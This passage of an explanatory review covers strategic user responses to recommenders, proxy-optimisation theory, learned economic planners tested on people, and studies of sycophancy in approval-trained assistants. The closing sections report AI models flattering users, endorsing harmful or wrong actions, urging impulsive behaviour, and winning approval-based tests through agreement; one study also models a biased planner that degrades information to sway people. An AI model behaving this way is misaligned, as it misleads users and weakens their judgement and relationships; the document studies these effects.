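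$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(B_t, Z_t)\right],$$

given what the user believes about the algorithm. $T$ is the user's own horizon, and if it is 1 the two kinds of user behave alike. Suppose that watching a cat video is worth 5 to someone, but that she expects it to fill each later slot with another cat video worth 1 instead of something worth 3. If she expects to see only one or two more items, she should watch it. If she expects three or more, she should skip a video she would have enjoyed.

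For the experiment, the researchers built a music player, recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person had two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The researchers told a random half that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told a third that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would pay more attention to listening time. The rest received no such information. The player actually chose songs at random for everyone, so the groups differed systematically only in what the researchers had told them.

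| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Told that likes count, against told nothing | 2.9 more likes and dislikes |
| Told that listening time counts, against told nothing | 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes |
| Expecting recommendations, against not expecting them | 3.6 more likes and dislikes, 3.0 more skips within five seconds, 6.9 more clicks on other controls |

People who believed that likes counted gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, against 6.4 for those who believed that listening time counted.

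Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that people who read the instructions about listening time gave fewer likes, even though those instructions didn't mention likes. They also note that the prospect of recommendations increased clicks on controls that the instructions never mentioned.

Simple obedience is therefore unlikely to explain all the results, but this doesn't prove that people were planning ahead. The promise of recommendations may just have made the task more interesting. If people were planning, information about which signals count should also have mattered more to those expecting recommendations. The researchers were surprised to find no clear sign of this, and suggest that people relied on a belief from other platforms that likes matter most. The differences between users fit planning better. The prospect of recommendations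 led people who used music services more than once a week to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 more among the rest, who had less to gain from good recommendations. Overall, the experiment provides strong evidence that beliefs about an algorithm change behaviour, but weaker evidence about why they do.

In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described adapting their behaviour in this way on real platforms, 28% didn't, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, apparently with quite varied results, and the question itself suggested examples of such behaviour. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid a feed full of similar ones.

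A like can therefore overstate or understate how much someone enjoyed a song. Cen and colleagues point out that this makes algorithms harder to compare. If a new recommender gets more likes in a test, users may prefer its suggestions, or they may enjoy them less and be trying harder to change them.

Some users also try to influence what others see. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 92 believed that their actions affected their own recommendations, and 32 had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who follow and share certain accounts to resist the suppression of marginalised groups.

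Strategic clicks needn't harm the platform. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* also describes a model in which users at first choose content strategically to influence their later recommendations, and the system can eventually tell their preferences apart. Users and the platform both benefit from good recommendations, so users often have a reason to make their tastes clear. By contrast, someone who understates her well-being to get more from a limited fund benefits from misleading the planner.

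A recommender can also learn from a temporary change in users' behaviour that was not meant to influence it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment on a content-moderation campaign intended to promote social good. The campaign changed users' behaviour, and the recommender learned from the change and altered their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, which the platform had not intended. It is less clear whether users were worse off, because such campaigns can also reveal preferences that the recommender had missed.

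### Optimising an incomplete measure

Even honest answers can leave out things that people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a world with $L$ attributes, each of which makes people better off when it rises. Utility $U(s)$ is how good the state $s$ is overall. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits how high the attributes can be at the same time, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. The system maximises a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes.

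Their example is a recommender whose designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table shows one possible path from an invented starting point, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

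| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare attention left | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises and then ends below where it started.

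Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is included.

That outcome isn't always harmful, so they also give a condition under which it is. For every level of utility $u$, the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

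must be compact. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, maximising the proxy eventually pushes utility down to any level, however low. The condition tends to hold when each attribute adds less and less to utility as it rises, or costs more and more of the others.

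In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm also depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In his example, a world contains happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can be negative, with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Utility is $x + y$, and the proxy is happiness alone. Compactness holds, and maximising the proxy raises happiness to about 4.25 and reduces beauty to 0. Utility falls if the world started with 3 of each, but rises slightly if it started with 2 of each.

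Compactness is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth rescales the utilities in his example so that they can't fall below zero. Every state keeps its place in the ranking and the proxy leads to the same poor outcome, but compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest value in the best possible states, so optimising the proxy never leads to the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, some omitted attribute is above its lowest value today, and every possible state in which it is at its lowest is worse than today, so optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing would have. In the example with happiness and beauty, Actual Balance holds if the world starts with 3 of each but not if it starts with 2 of each.

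Actual Balance guarantees harm, but harm can also occur without it. In the recommender example, utility starts at 16. A state with no diversity, or one with no community well-being, can still reach 17.3 if the other three attributes share the available attention. Actual Balance therefore fails, but optimising the proxy still reduces utility to 14.1 because it drives both diversity and community well-being to zero.

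Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy regularly, so that the system trades only between the attributes that currently matter most and least and holds the others fixed. Neth objects that designers would have to measure every attribute and its effect on utility, and that they usually adopt a proxy because they can't. He also notes that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon harm begins, and that the model leaves out strategic behaviour.

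Neth points out that the model's first theorem also covers a proxy that people don't value in itself, such as a survey score. If a service has to divide its staff between helping people and improving the answers, and the score depends only on the answers, maximising the score will eventually leave nobody to help people. But some ways of changing the answers take almost no resources, such as no longer surveying the unhappy. The theorem then gives no reason to expect the service to get worse, though the score will no longer show whether it has.

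## Learned planners and fixed rules compared

A planner that measures money instead of survey answers avoids most report effects, because nobody has to say how they feel. Koster and colleagues trained a planner to raise the total that players take home from a game, then tested it on real people against several fixed rules. The game contains both dangers of dependable help: players can live off what others put back, and players who receive nothing can't put anything back.

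### The common-pool game

Four players share a pool that starts at 200 units and can never hold more. In each round, a planner divides the pool among them. Each player returns as much of their share as they like and keeps the rest, which the researchers call surplus. Returned units grow by 40% before they re-enter the pool. If the pool reaches zero, it stays empty and nobody earns any more. If players keep 29% of every share, the growth replaces what they take, and together they can keep about 57 units a round from a full pool for as long as the game lasts.

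*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study, gives an example of how quickly a pool can shrink. Four players receive 50 units each. Two return nothing, one returns 14 and one returns 28. The 42 returned units grow to 58.8, so the pool has shrunk by over 70% from its original 200 units in one round.

The fixed rules all divide the pool by the same formula:

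$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

Here $e_{i,t}$ is the offer to player $i$ in round $t$, $R_t$ is the size of the pool, and $c_{i,t-1}$ is what the player returned in the previous round. The weight $w$ sets how much of the pool the planner shares equally, and the planner divides the rest in proportion to what each player returned. After the example round, the offers would be:

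| Returned last round | Equal shares ($w=1$) | Mixed ($w=0.5$) | Proportional shares ($w=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 14.7 | 26.95 | 39.2 |
| 14 | 14.7 | 17.15 | 19.6 |
| 0 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
| 0 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |

Equal shares give players little reason to return anything, because someone who returns one unit adds 1.4 to the pool but gets only 0.35 back in the next round. Proportional shares reward returning, but a player who returns nothing in one round receives nothing in the next, so they have nothing left to return and are permanently excluded.

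### The first experiment

Koster and colleagues trained their simulated players on 537 games that people had played under a wide range of sharing rules. They then trained the planner, a neural network, on 40-round games, froze it and tested it with new people.

The original players had experienced many sharing rules, so the data contained information about how people change their returns when the rule changes. Lucas's objection would have applied to data from a single rule.

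The first experiment had 160 groups of four, 40 under each policy. Players did not know that the game lasted 40 rounds, and the researchers paid them for a randomly chosen number of rounds to discourage planning around the end. The Gini coefficient measures inequality of earnings, from 0 if everyone earns the same to nearly 1 if one person earns everything.

| Policy | Games that lasted, with at least one active player | Games that lasted, with all four active | Gini coefficient |
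|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0% | just under 0.4 |
| Learned planner | 65% | 36% or 55% | just over 0.2 |

The last survival figure is uncertain because of the paper's wording. The paper reports that 65% of games lasted and that "55% of these" had all four players, which would be 36% of all games. But 65% of 40 games is 26, and no whole number of games out of 26 comes to 55%. The researchers may have meant 55% of all games, since 22 out of 40 is 55%.

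The learned planner produced about 150% more surplus than proportional shares, the best of the fixed rules. Games under the planner didn't last significantly longer, but more players stayed active. Inequality was low under equal shares because most groups had emptied the pool and everyone had earned little.

Among games that lasted to the end, higher surplus went with more inequality under proportional shares (a correlation of 0.69) but less inequality under the learned planner (−0.5), even though the planner had not been rewarded for equality. The preprint's simulations suggest one reason why excluding players reduces surplus. When only one player is left, that player tends to return more than is needed to keep the pool full, and the excess is lost because the pool can't exceed 200.

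### What the planner had learned

The learned planner concentrated its offers when the pool was low and shared more equally as it filled. To check that the size of the pool caused this change, the researchers gave the planner false readings of it in a simulation. The planner behaved much like the proportional rule when the reading was 90% too low, and shared more equally when the reading was too high.

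When players returned too little, the planner also excluded them, typically for one to five rounds, and then made them a more generous offer. A brief exclusion gives players a reason to return more and still lets them do so later. Koster and colleagues suggest that the planner coaxes players with generous offers. Their evidence is that its offers were most closely related to what players returned in the same round, not the round before. Some of that relation is inevitable, because players cannot return more than they have received.

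The planner could have used its memory of earlier rounds to model each player in detail. But a version without memory, which was given only the last round and the current pool, did almost as well. This suggests that a much simpler policy might be enough.

### A rule written from the planner's behaviour

The researchers then distilled the planner, meaning that they wrote a simpler rule to reproduce the main features of its behaviour. They kept the earlier formula but let the equal part depend on the size of the pool:

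$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

The high exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full:

| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer to a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 170 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Players could only return whole units, so an offer below 1 effectively excludes a player. A player who returns nothing is excluded until the pool reaches about 169, and gets a substantial offer only when the pool is nearly full. With lower exponents, the rule let players back in earlier, but its offers were too small for them to participate properly.

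The result is a fixed rule, but the researchers chose its exponent by testing many values on the simulated players and keeping the one that produced the most surplus.

They tested the rule in two experiments and ran a fourth to see what happens when people play repeatedly:

- In Experiment 2, 40 groups played under each of three policies: the original learned planner, the distilled rule and proportional shares.
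- In Experiment 3, 80 groups played under the distilled rule and 80 under a new planner. The researchers had trained the new planner on imitations based on 990 games, including games under the first planner and the distilled rule.
- In Experiment 4, 40 groups played three games in a row under the new planner and 40 under proportional shares, with extra instructions on how to keep the pool going. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

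Koster and colleagues report most of these results as test statistics, which can be roughly converted into the chance that a randomly chosen group under one policy did better than a randomly chosen group under the other. A 50% chance would mean no difference.

| Experiment | Comparison | Chance of higher surplus | Chance of lower inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned planner against proportional | 71% | 68% |
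| 2 | Learned planner against proportional | 69% | not given |
| 2 | Distilled rule against proportional | 66% | 77% |
| 2 | Distilled rule against learned planner | no significant difference | 74% |
| 3 | Distilled rule against new planner | 39% | 76% |
| 4, first game | New planner against proportional | 64% | not given |
| 4, second game | New planner against proportional | 82% | not given |
| 4, third game | New planner against proportional | 89% | not given |

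The paper gives survival percentages only for the first experiment, but in the second, both the learned planner and the distilled rule kept more players active than proportional shares did.

The distilled rule did about as well as the learned planner in Experiment 2 and slightly worse than the new planner in Experiment 3. It produced less inequality both times. But Experiment 2 doesn't show that the two were equally good. With 40 groups per policy, a difference had to reach about 63% to be significant, so an advantage as small as the 61% in Experiment 3 would probably have gone unnoticed. Experiment 3 used both a retrained planner and a larger sample, so retraining may have improved the planner, or the larger sample may have revealed an existing advantage.

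### Why players preferred the rule

Players in Experiment 3 clearly preferred the distilled rule to the new planner, even though they earned less with it on average. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were keener to play with it again.

However, the researchers told players under the rule that the manager would give to everyone when the pool was full and favour those who had returned the most when it was low. They told players under the learned planner only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Some of the preference may therefore be for a manager whose behaviour players could predict. The information may also have affected earnings, since people who know that everyone receives an offer when the pool is full have more reason to fill it.

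This makes the comparison unfair as a test of the allocations themselves. But if an operator can explain a simple rule and can't explain a neural network, the rule would have this advantage outside the laboratory too. A further experiment could separate the effect of the allocations from the effect of the explanation by giving neither group an explanation.

The allocations may also have contributed. According to the preprint, the learned planners sometimes excluded players who had returned a sizeable amount in the previous round, and did so more often than the distilled rule. That could easily look arbitrary to the excluded player.

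These experiments measured well-being as money, summed with equal weight for each player, and in Experiment 3 the policy with the higher score was less equal and less popular. A planner trained on players' ratings might have been closer to the distilled rule. In further simulations, the researchers added a penalty for inequality to the new planner's objective, and it produced more equal earnings but less surplus. The inequality under the planner therefore came at least partly from its objective, rather than from any general feature of learned policies.

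### Learning and what a rule responds to

What a policy responds to seems to have mattered more than whether training or a person produced it. In the first experiment, the learned planner did far better than the three fixed rules, but it responded to the size of the pool and they did not. When the researchers wrote a fixed rule that also responded to the pool, most of the gap disappeared.

Learning still helped the researchers find the policy. None of the original fixed rules combined strictness during a shortage with equal sharing in times of plenty. After studying the planner, the researchers wrote one that did. They conclude that machine learning could inform human policymakers instead of replacing them.

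This finding comes from a small game, where a good policy needs little more than the size of the pool and the latest returns. A short formula might not capture a good policy for a tax system or a health service. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, argues that reinforcement learning is most valuable where a problem is too large to solve exactly. In his simulations, exact methods generally do as well or better where they are feasible.

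### A second distilled rule, on networks

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, studied a more complicated version using only simulated people. Each of 50 people has a local pool and shares it with their neighbours in a network, so everyone belongs to several overlapping pools. Each person contributes either to all of their pools or to none. Someone whose resources fall below a minimum can't contribute, which creates a poverty trap like the one under proportional shares.

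Equal sharing again drove cooperation and resources to nearly zero. Proportional sharing kept about half the population cooperating but again produced high inequality, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. A learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100% on networks with a few highly connected people, and the Gini coefficient was about 0.3.

Training succeeded only with help from fixed rules. If a planner makes poor allocations early, cooperation collapses and rarely recovers, so the planner has few successes to learn from. Oin and colleagues therefore let hand-written rules, which they call teachers, control some of the early training games. In some versions, they also rewarded the planner for imitating the teachers. They ran each version eight times and counted a run as successful if cooperation ended above 90%.

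| Teachers | Rewarded for imitation | Successful runs | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 of 8 | 5% |
| Equal, proportional and distilled rule | No | 0 of 8 | 24% |
| Equal and proportional | Yes | 0 of 8 | 61% |
| Equal, proportional and distilled rule | Yes | 7 of 8 | 94% |

The distilled rule here is Koster and colleagues' rule, adapted to local pools. The successful planner was rewarded for imitating it, but that reward faded to zero halfway through training, so the planner didn't just copy the rule. Even so, these runs give little support to the idea that a learning system will find a good policy on its own.

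Oin and colleagues then distilled their own planner into a rule that mixes three ways of dividing a local pool: equally, in proportion to contributions, or entirely to the person at its centre. The mixture depends on the local group's wealth and on how many neighbours the central person has. When that person has few neighbours, the rule sometimes leaves more of the pool with them. When they have a middling number, it mostly rewards contributions. When they have many, it shares the pool more equally once the group is wealthy.

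The researchers tested both policies on new networks for 20,000 steps, a hundred times the length of a training game. The distilled rule kept cooperation high on all four types of network. The learned planner did well at first, but on two of the types cooperation later fell and inequality rose sharply. A simpler version of the rule, which did not account for how many neighbours people had, also did badly except where everyone had the same number. The results fit the earlier finding that a rule's inputs matter most, and suggest that a simple rule can work better than the learned planner it came from when conditions differ from training.

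### Taxpayers who learn

The imitated players in the pool game respond only in ways that resemble past human play. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, took a different approach and let the simulated people learn as well. The people gather resources, trade and build houses, while a planner sets the tax rates for each income bracket at the start of every tax year. The tax revenue goes back to everyone in equal parts. A person with money $C$ who has done an amount of labour $L$ has utility

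$$u = \frac{C^{1-\eta} - 1}{1 - \eta} - L,$$

where $\eta$ determines how quickly extra money loses its value. Each person learns to maximise their own utility, and the planner learns to maximise social welfare. It does so in two versions: one uses a weighted average of utilities that gives more weight to people on low incomes, and the other uses equality multiplied by productivity.

When the planner and the people learn at the same time, the planner can't easily distinguish a bad tax from one the people haven't adjusted to yet. The researchers therefore exposed the people to widely varying random taxes before the planner began to optimise, so that it could learn from people who had experienced many policies, as in the pool game.

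The study compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly they respond to tax. The formula is optimal in an economy where everyone makes a single decision. The learned planner arrived at nearly the same tax rates and welfare there, which is good evidence that the training method works. In a ten-year economy with four people, the planner achieved 8% higher welfare than the formula under the first definition and 12% higher under the second.

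The simulated people also learned to game the tax system to owe less. A model with a single decision leaves out strategies that depend on timing. Suppose a government taxes the first 50 of each year's income at 40% and anything above that at 20%. A person who earns 50 in each of two years pays 40 in total, while someone who earns 100 in one year and nothing in the next pays 30. The learned planner achieved its gains despite such behaviour because it encountered the people's strategies during training.

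Zheng and colleagues claim that their approach "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its simulated people adapt to the policy. The claim is right in that the approach does not hold behaviour fixed. But the researchers chose the simulated people's preferences and options, so a forecast can be wrong if those of real taxpayers differ. The researchers warn against applying the results to any real economy.

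The study also doesn't show that learned policies beat fixed ones in general. The formula did as well as the planner in the economy it was designed for, but fell behind in an economy with trade and later years, neither of which the formula accounts for. A fixed tax schedule with the planner's final rates might have achieved much of the gain.

### Short and long horizons

In Koster and colleagues' experiments, the original planner, the version without memory and the retrained planner all learned to maximise the total over 40 rounds. The experiments did not include a myopic planner, so they can't show how much of the success came from the long horizon.

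The rules of the game suggest that the planner's horizon mattered a great deal. A planner with a horizon of one round scores only what players keep in that round, so it does best by giving everything to whoever returns the least. In the example with 58.8 units left, it would give them all to the two players who had returned nothing. If those players again kept everything, the planner would score 58.8 and the game would be over. A planner with a long horizon could score nearly as much in every round once the pool had recovered.

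*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) compares myopic and forward-looking planners that control information instead of money. In its model, people decide one after another whether to try a restaurant that may be good or bad. Each person gets a private message about the restaurant and sees what earlier people chose. The planner can pay to make a message more accurate. Once opinion is strong enough, people follow the crowd regardless of their own message, so later people learn nothing from their choices.

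Suppose, with invented figures, that ordinary messages are 70% accurate, a person who chooses wrongly loses 1, and the planner loses 0.15 by sending a perfectly accurate message. Earlier choices have left people thinking there is only a 10% chance that the restaurant is good. The next person will stay away even if an ordinary message recommends it, and has an expected loss of 0.1. A myopic planner won't accept a loss of 0.15 to prevent that. Without a perfect message, opinion never changes, and everyone who follows has the same expected loss. One perfect message would reveal the truth to them all, so sending it is worthwhile as long as the planner gives each person's loss more than a third of the weight it gives the previous person's.

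In this case, looking ahead helps people because the planner wants them to choose well. Arghal and colleagues also study a biased planner that wants everyone to pick the restaurant, whether it is good or bad. If opinion already favours the restaurant, this planner may spend resources to make messages less accurate, so that bad news can't change anyone's mind. When biased planners preferred the wrong option, they reduced people's welfare by 40% to 50%. Planners that took account of how people learn from each other had far more influence than myopic ones, whether that influence helped or harmed people.

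The researchers either calculated the planner's best policy or asked a language model to act as the planner, so none of these planners learned through reinforcement learning. They also simulated the people with mathematical or language models. Each person made only one choice, so nobody could gain by behaving differently to influence the planner. The study shows how a longer horizon can magnify the effect of a planner's aims, but it doesn't cover incentive effects.

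### Where simulated people may mislead

All four studies rely on simulated people to find or evaluate a policy, and each makes different assumptions about how people respond.

| Study | How simulated people respond | Tested on real people? |
|---|---|---|
| Koster and colleagues | As earlier players did in similar situations | Yes |
| Zheng and colleagues | By learning to maximise a utility function chosen by the researchers | No |
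| Oin and colleagues | By copying neighbours, more often when those neighbours earn more | No |
| Arghal and colleagues | By updating beliefs rationally, or as a language model does | No |

The simulation by Koster and colleagues has the best support, since it closely predicted surplus, inequality and survival in new human games. It also predicted how people would respond to the distilled rule before anyone had played under it. But people always played the same game, in groups of four and for small stakes. The researchers also selected simulated players partly for producing high surplus under the fixed rules and low surplus under a random one, rather than purely for how accurately they matched people, although this worked well here.

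In Experiment 4, surplus rose from the first game to the third under the new planner but fell under proportional shares. Networks that imitate players could miss such changes if they are trained on single games, because they have no examples of how people change from one game to the next. When a planner is trained on these networks, its effects on experienced players are left to chance.

The simulated people in the network study copy their neighbours and form no expectations about the future. One may start contributing because a neighbour who contributes is doing well, but never because a new rule will bring rewards later. The study therefore can't show what would happen if people understood the rule and planned around it.

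A policy based on wrong assumptions about how people think can perform poorly. In simulations by Arghal and colleagues, language models reacted too little to messages that agreed with their existing beliefs and too much to messages that contradicted them. The policy that was optimal for perfectly rational people did noticeably worse when applied to these models. Rawat likewise lists dependence on accurate simulators among the main limits of reinforcement learning, along with the risk that training settles on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong.

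### Continual updating and commitment

Every learned planner tested with real players was frozen during play. Koster and colleagues retrained theirs once, between experiments, which is only a small step towards a continually updated system. None of the four studies tested people who knew that a planner would learn from their behaviour and then apply what it learned to them.

One advantage of freezing the planner, visible in Experiment 4, is that players can learn from experience how it treats them and adjust, even if nobody can explain it to them. If they had simply become better at the game in general, surplus should also have risen under proportional shares. Retraining the planner after every game would make some of that experience out of date.

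Retraining would also give players a new reason to act strategically. Suppose the planner learns from the same four people each week. A player who keeps returning most of her offer after a brief exclusion shows that exclusion works on her, and the next version may use it more often. She might do better to respond badly to exclusion, even if that hurts her at first, so that the planner learns to avoid it. The players in the experiments had no such motive because they would never play under the next version.

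Under the distilled rule, a promise such as "everyone gets a share when the pool is full" is easy to make and check. A continually updated planner would follow that policy only until training produced one that scored better, which is the problem of rules versus discretion. Repeated retraining could also end in a policy that is stable but not the best.

Policies that never change also have drawbacks. The learned planner in the network study worked well in conditions like those it was trained in, but failed in longer games on new networks. A fixed rule could fail in the same way if players changed. Experiment 3 suggests that retraining can improve a planner somewhat, and an operator who never updates the planner misses that improvement.

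The pool game is also an unusually easy test of commitment. Excluding a player who returns nothing helps to refill the pool straight away, so a patient planner has good reason to do it even if exclusion never changes anyone's behaviour. Sharing with everyone when the pool is full sacrifices little, because the pool can't store any extra returns. In the helping example, by contrast, each refusal immediately loses 1 unit of well-being and brings benefits only through people's expectations. A planner can therefore do well in the pool game without being able to keep a promise that lowers well-being in the short run. To test that ability, researchers would need a game in which refusing help does immediate harm and players know whether the planner is free to change its policy.

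## What assistants trained on approval do to people's later behaviour

The planners in the pool game affected people through the shares they handed out. An assistant affects people mainly through its replies, and training on approval favours replies that people like. Whether this training changes how people live depends on how it affects the assistant's behaviour and how that behaviour affects what people later do. Most evidence for the first effect comes from companies and from tests of finished models, while the evidence for the second comes from studies of users.

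The conduct that worries researchers most is sycophancy, which means agreeing with people or flattering them without good grounds.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of the first link is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By 27 April it was clear something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

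OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. One update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means that an answer went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably increased sycophancy further. Changes to how the model used its memory of users also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

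This is moderate evidence for the first link, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison between versions trained with and without the ratings. It also called its explanation an early assessment. The hearts experiment at Meta isolates the effect of approval better, because its three models differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. But its most visible side effect was needless goodbyes, which are less worrying than encouragement to act on impulse.

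The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour before release, though none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The ratings were also a reward in training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass the A/B test.

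In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help if people tire of flattery but could still reward flattery if they don't.

### Agreement in finished models

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They gave the models prompts in which people described something they had done or might do, then used another language model to judge whether each reply endorsed the action.

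One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The researchers chose cases where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Another set contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

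The third set contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. People who answered them endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the paper reports a rate 48% higher for the models. Its chart appears to show this gap in percentage points, which would mean that the models endorsed the action about 87% of the time.

These rates leave out replies that neither endorsed nor rejected the action. In the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to ordinary requests took a clear side, as did 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful actions. The rates therefore show which way models leaned when they took a side, not how often users would receive an endorsement. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 family. Companies have since released several newer generations, so current assistants may behave differently.

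Finding sycophancy in a finished model also doesn't show where it came from. The model could have picked it up from the text it learned to imitate or from examples its developers wrote. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality than replies that disapproved of their conduct, so rewarding a model for such ratings would push it toward sycophancy.

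### One conversation about a conflict

The same experiments tested the second link. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. All of them then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

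| Experiment | People | Effect of agreement on belief in being right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Sycophancy had a clear effect each time, but its effect on making amends was a third as large in the live conversations as in the first experiment. People may be harder to sway about a quarrel they remember than one they have just read about. The smaller figures are the better guide because the live conversations are closer to real use.

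A warmer tone did not change these judgments, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, yet it influenced them just as much. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Participants often described sycophantic models as fair or honest, even when the models had only repeated the participants' own views.

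The other group received criticism, which may have made its members more apologetic, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from agreement. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

Almost all the outcomes are also intentions. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. The letters are closer to behaviour than ratings are, but nobody followed up to see whether participants made up with the other person. The "dependence" in the paper's title is also largely a stated intention. After receiving agreement, participants were 13% more willing to ask the same adviser about a similar problem, but people can like an adviser and intend to come back without depending on it.

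### Three weeks of agreement

A longer experiment solves some of these problems. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Most discussed personal problems with an assistant in 12 sessions, and the rest had no assistant. The researchers instructed the same model, GPT-4o, to agree with some people and to challenge others. For a neutral group, they added a second step that removed any remaining validation from the replies.

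People in the sycophantic group felt more understood by their assistant than those in the neutral group, and the difference grew over the three weeks. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to close friends and family. They still preferred people, but by 0.37 points less than the neutral group did on a seven-point scale. They also reported being less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70).

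However, they did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them, and their mood was no different from that of the other groups with an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a sycophantic assistant raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Their analysis supports this, because satisfaction was related to how closely the assistant matched the people in someone's life, and not just to how understood the assistant made them feel. But satisfaction was an exploratory measure and the difference was small, so another team would need to replicate the effect before it could count as established.

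The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. The neutral assistant had gone through an extra step to prevent the tendency to agree with users that ordinary models have, so switching from an ordinary assistant to a more sycophantic one might have a smaller effect. The topics were situations where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People asking everyday questions, such as how to use a spreadsheet, would presumably notice little difference.

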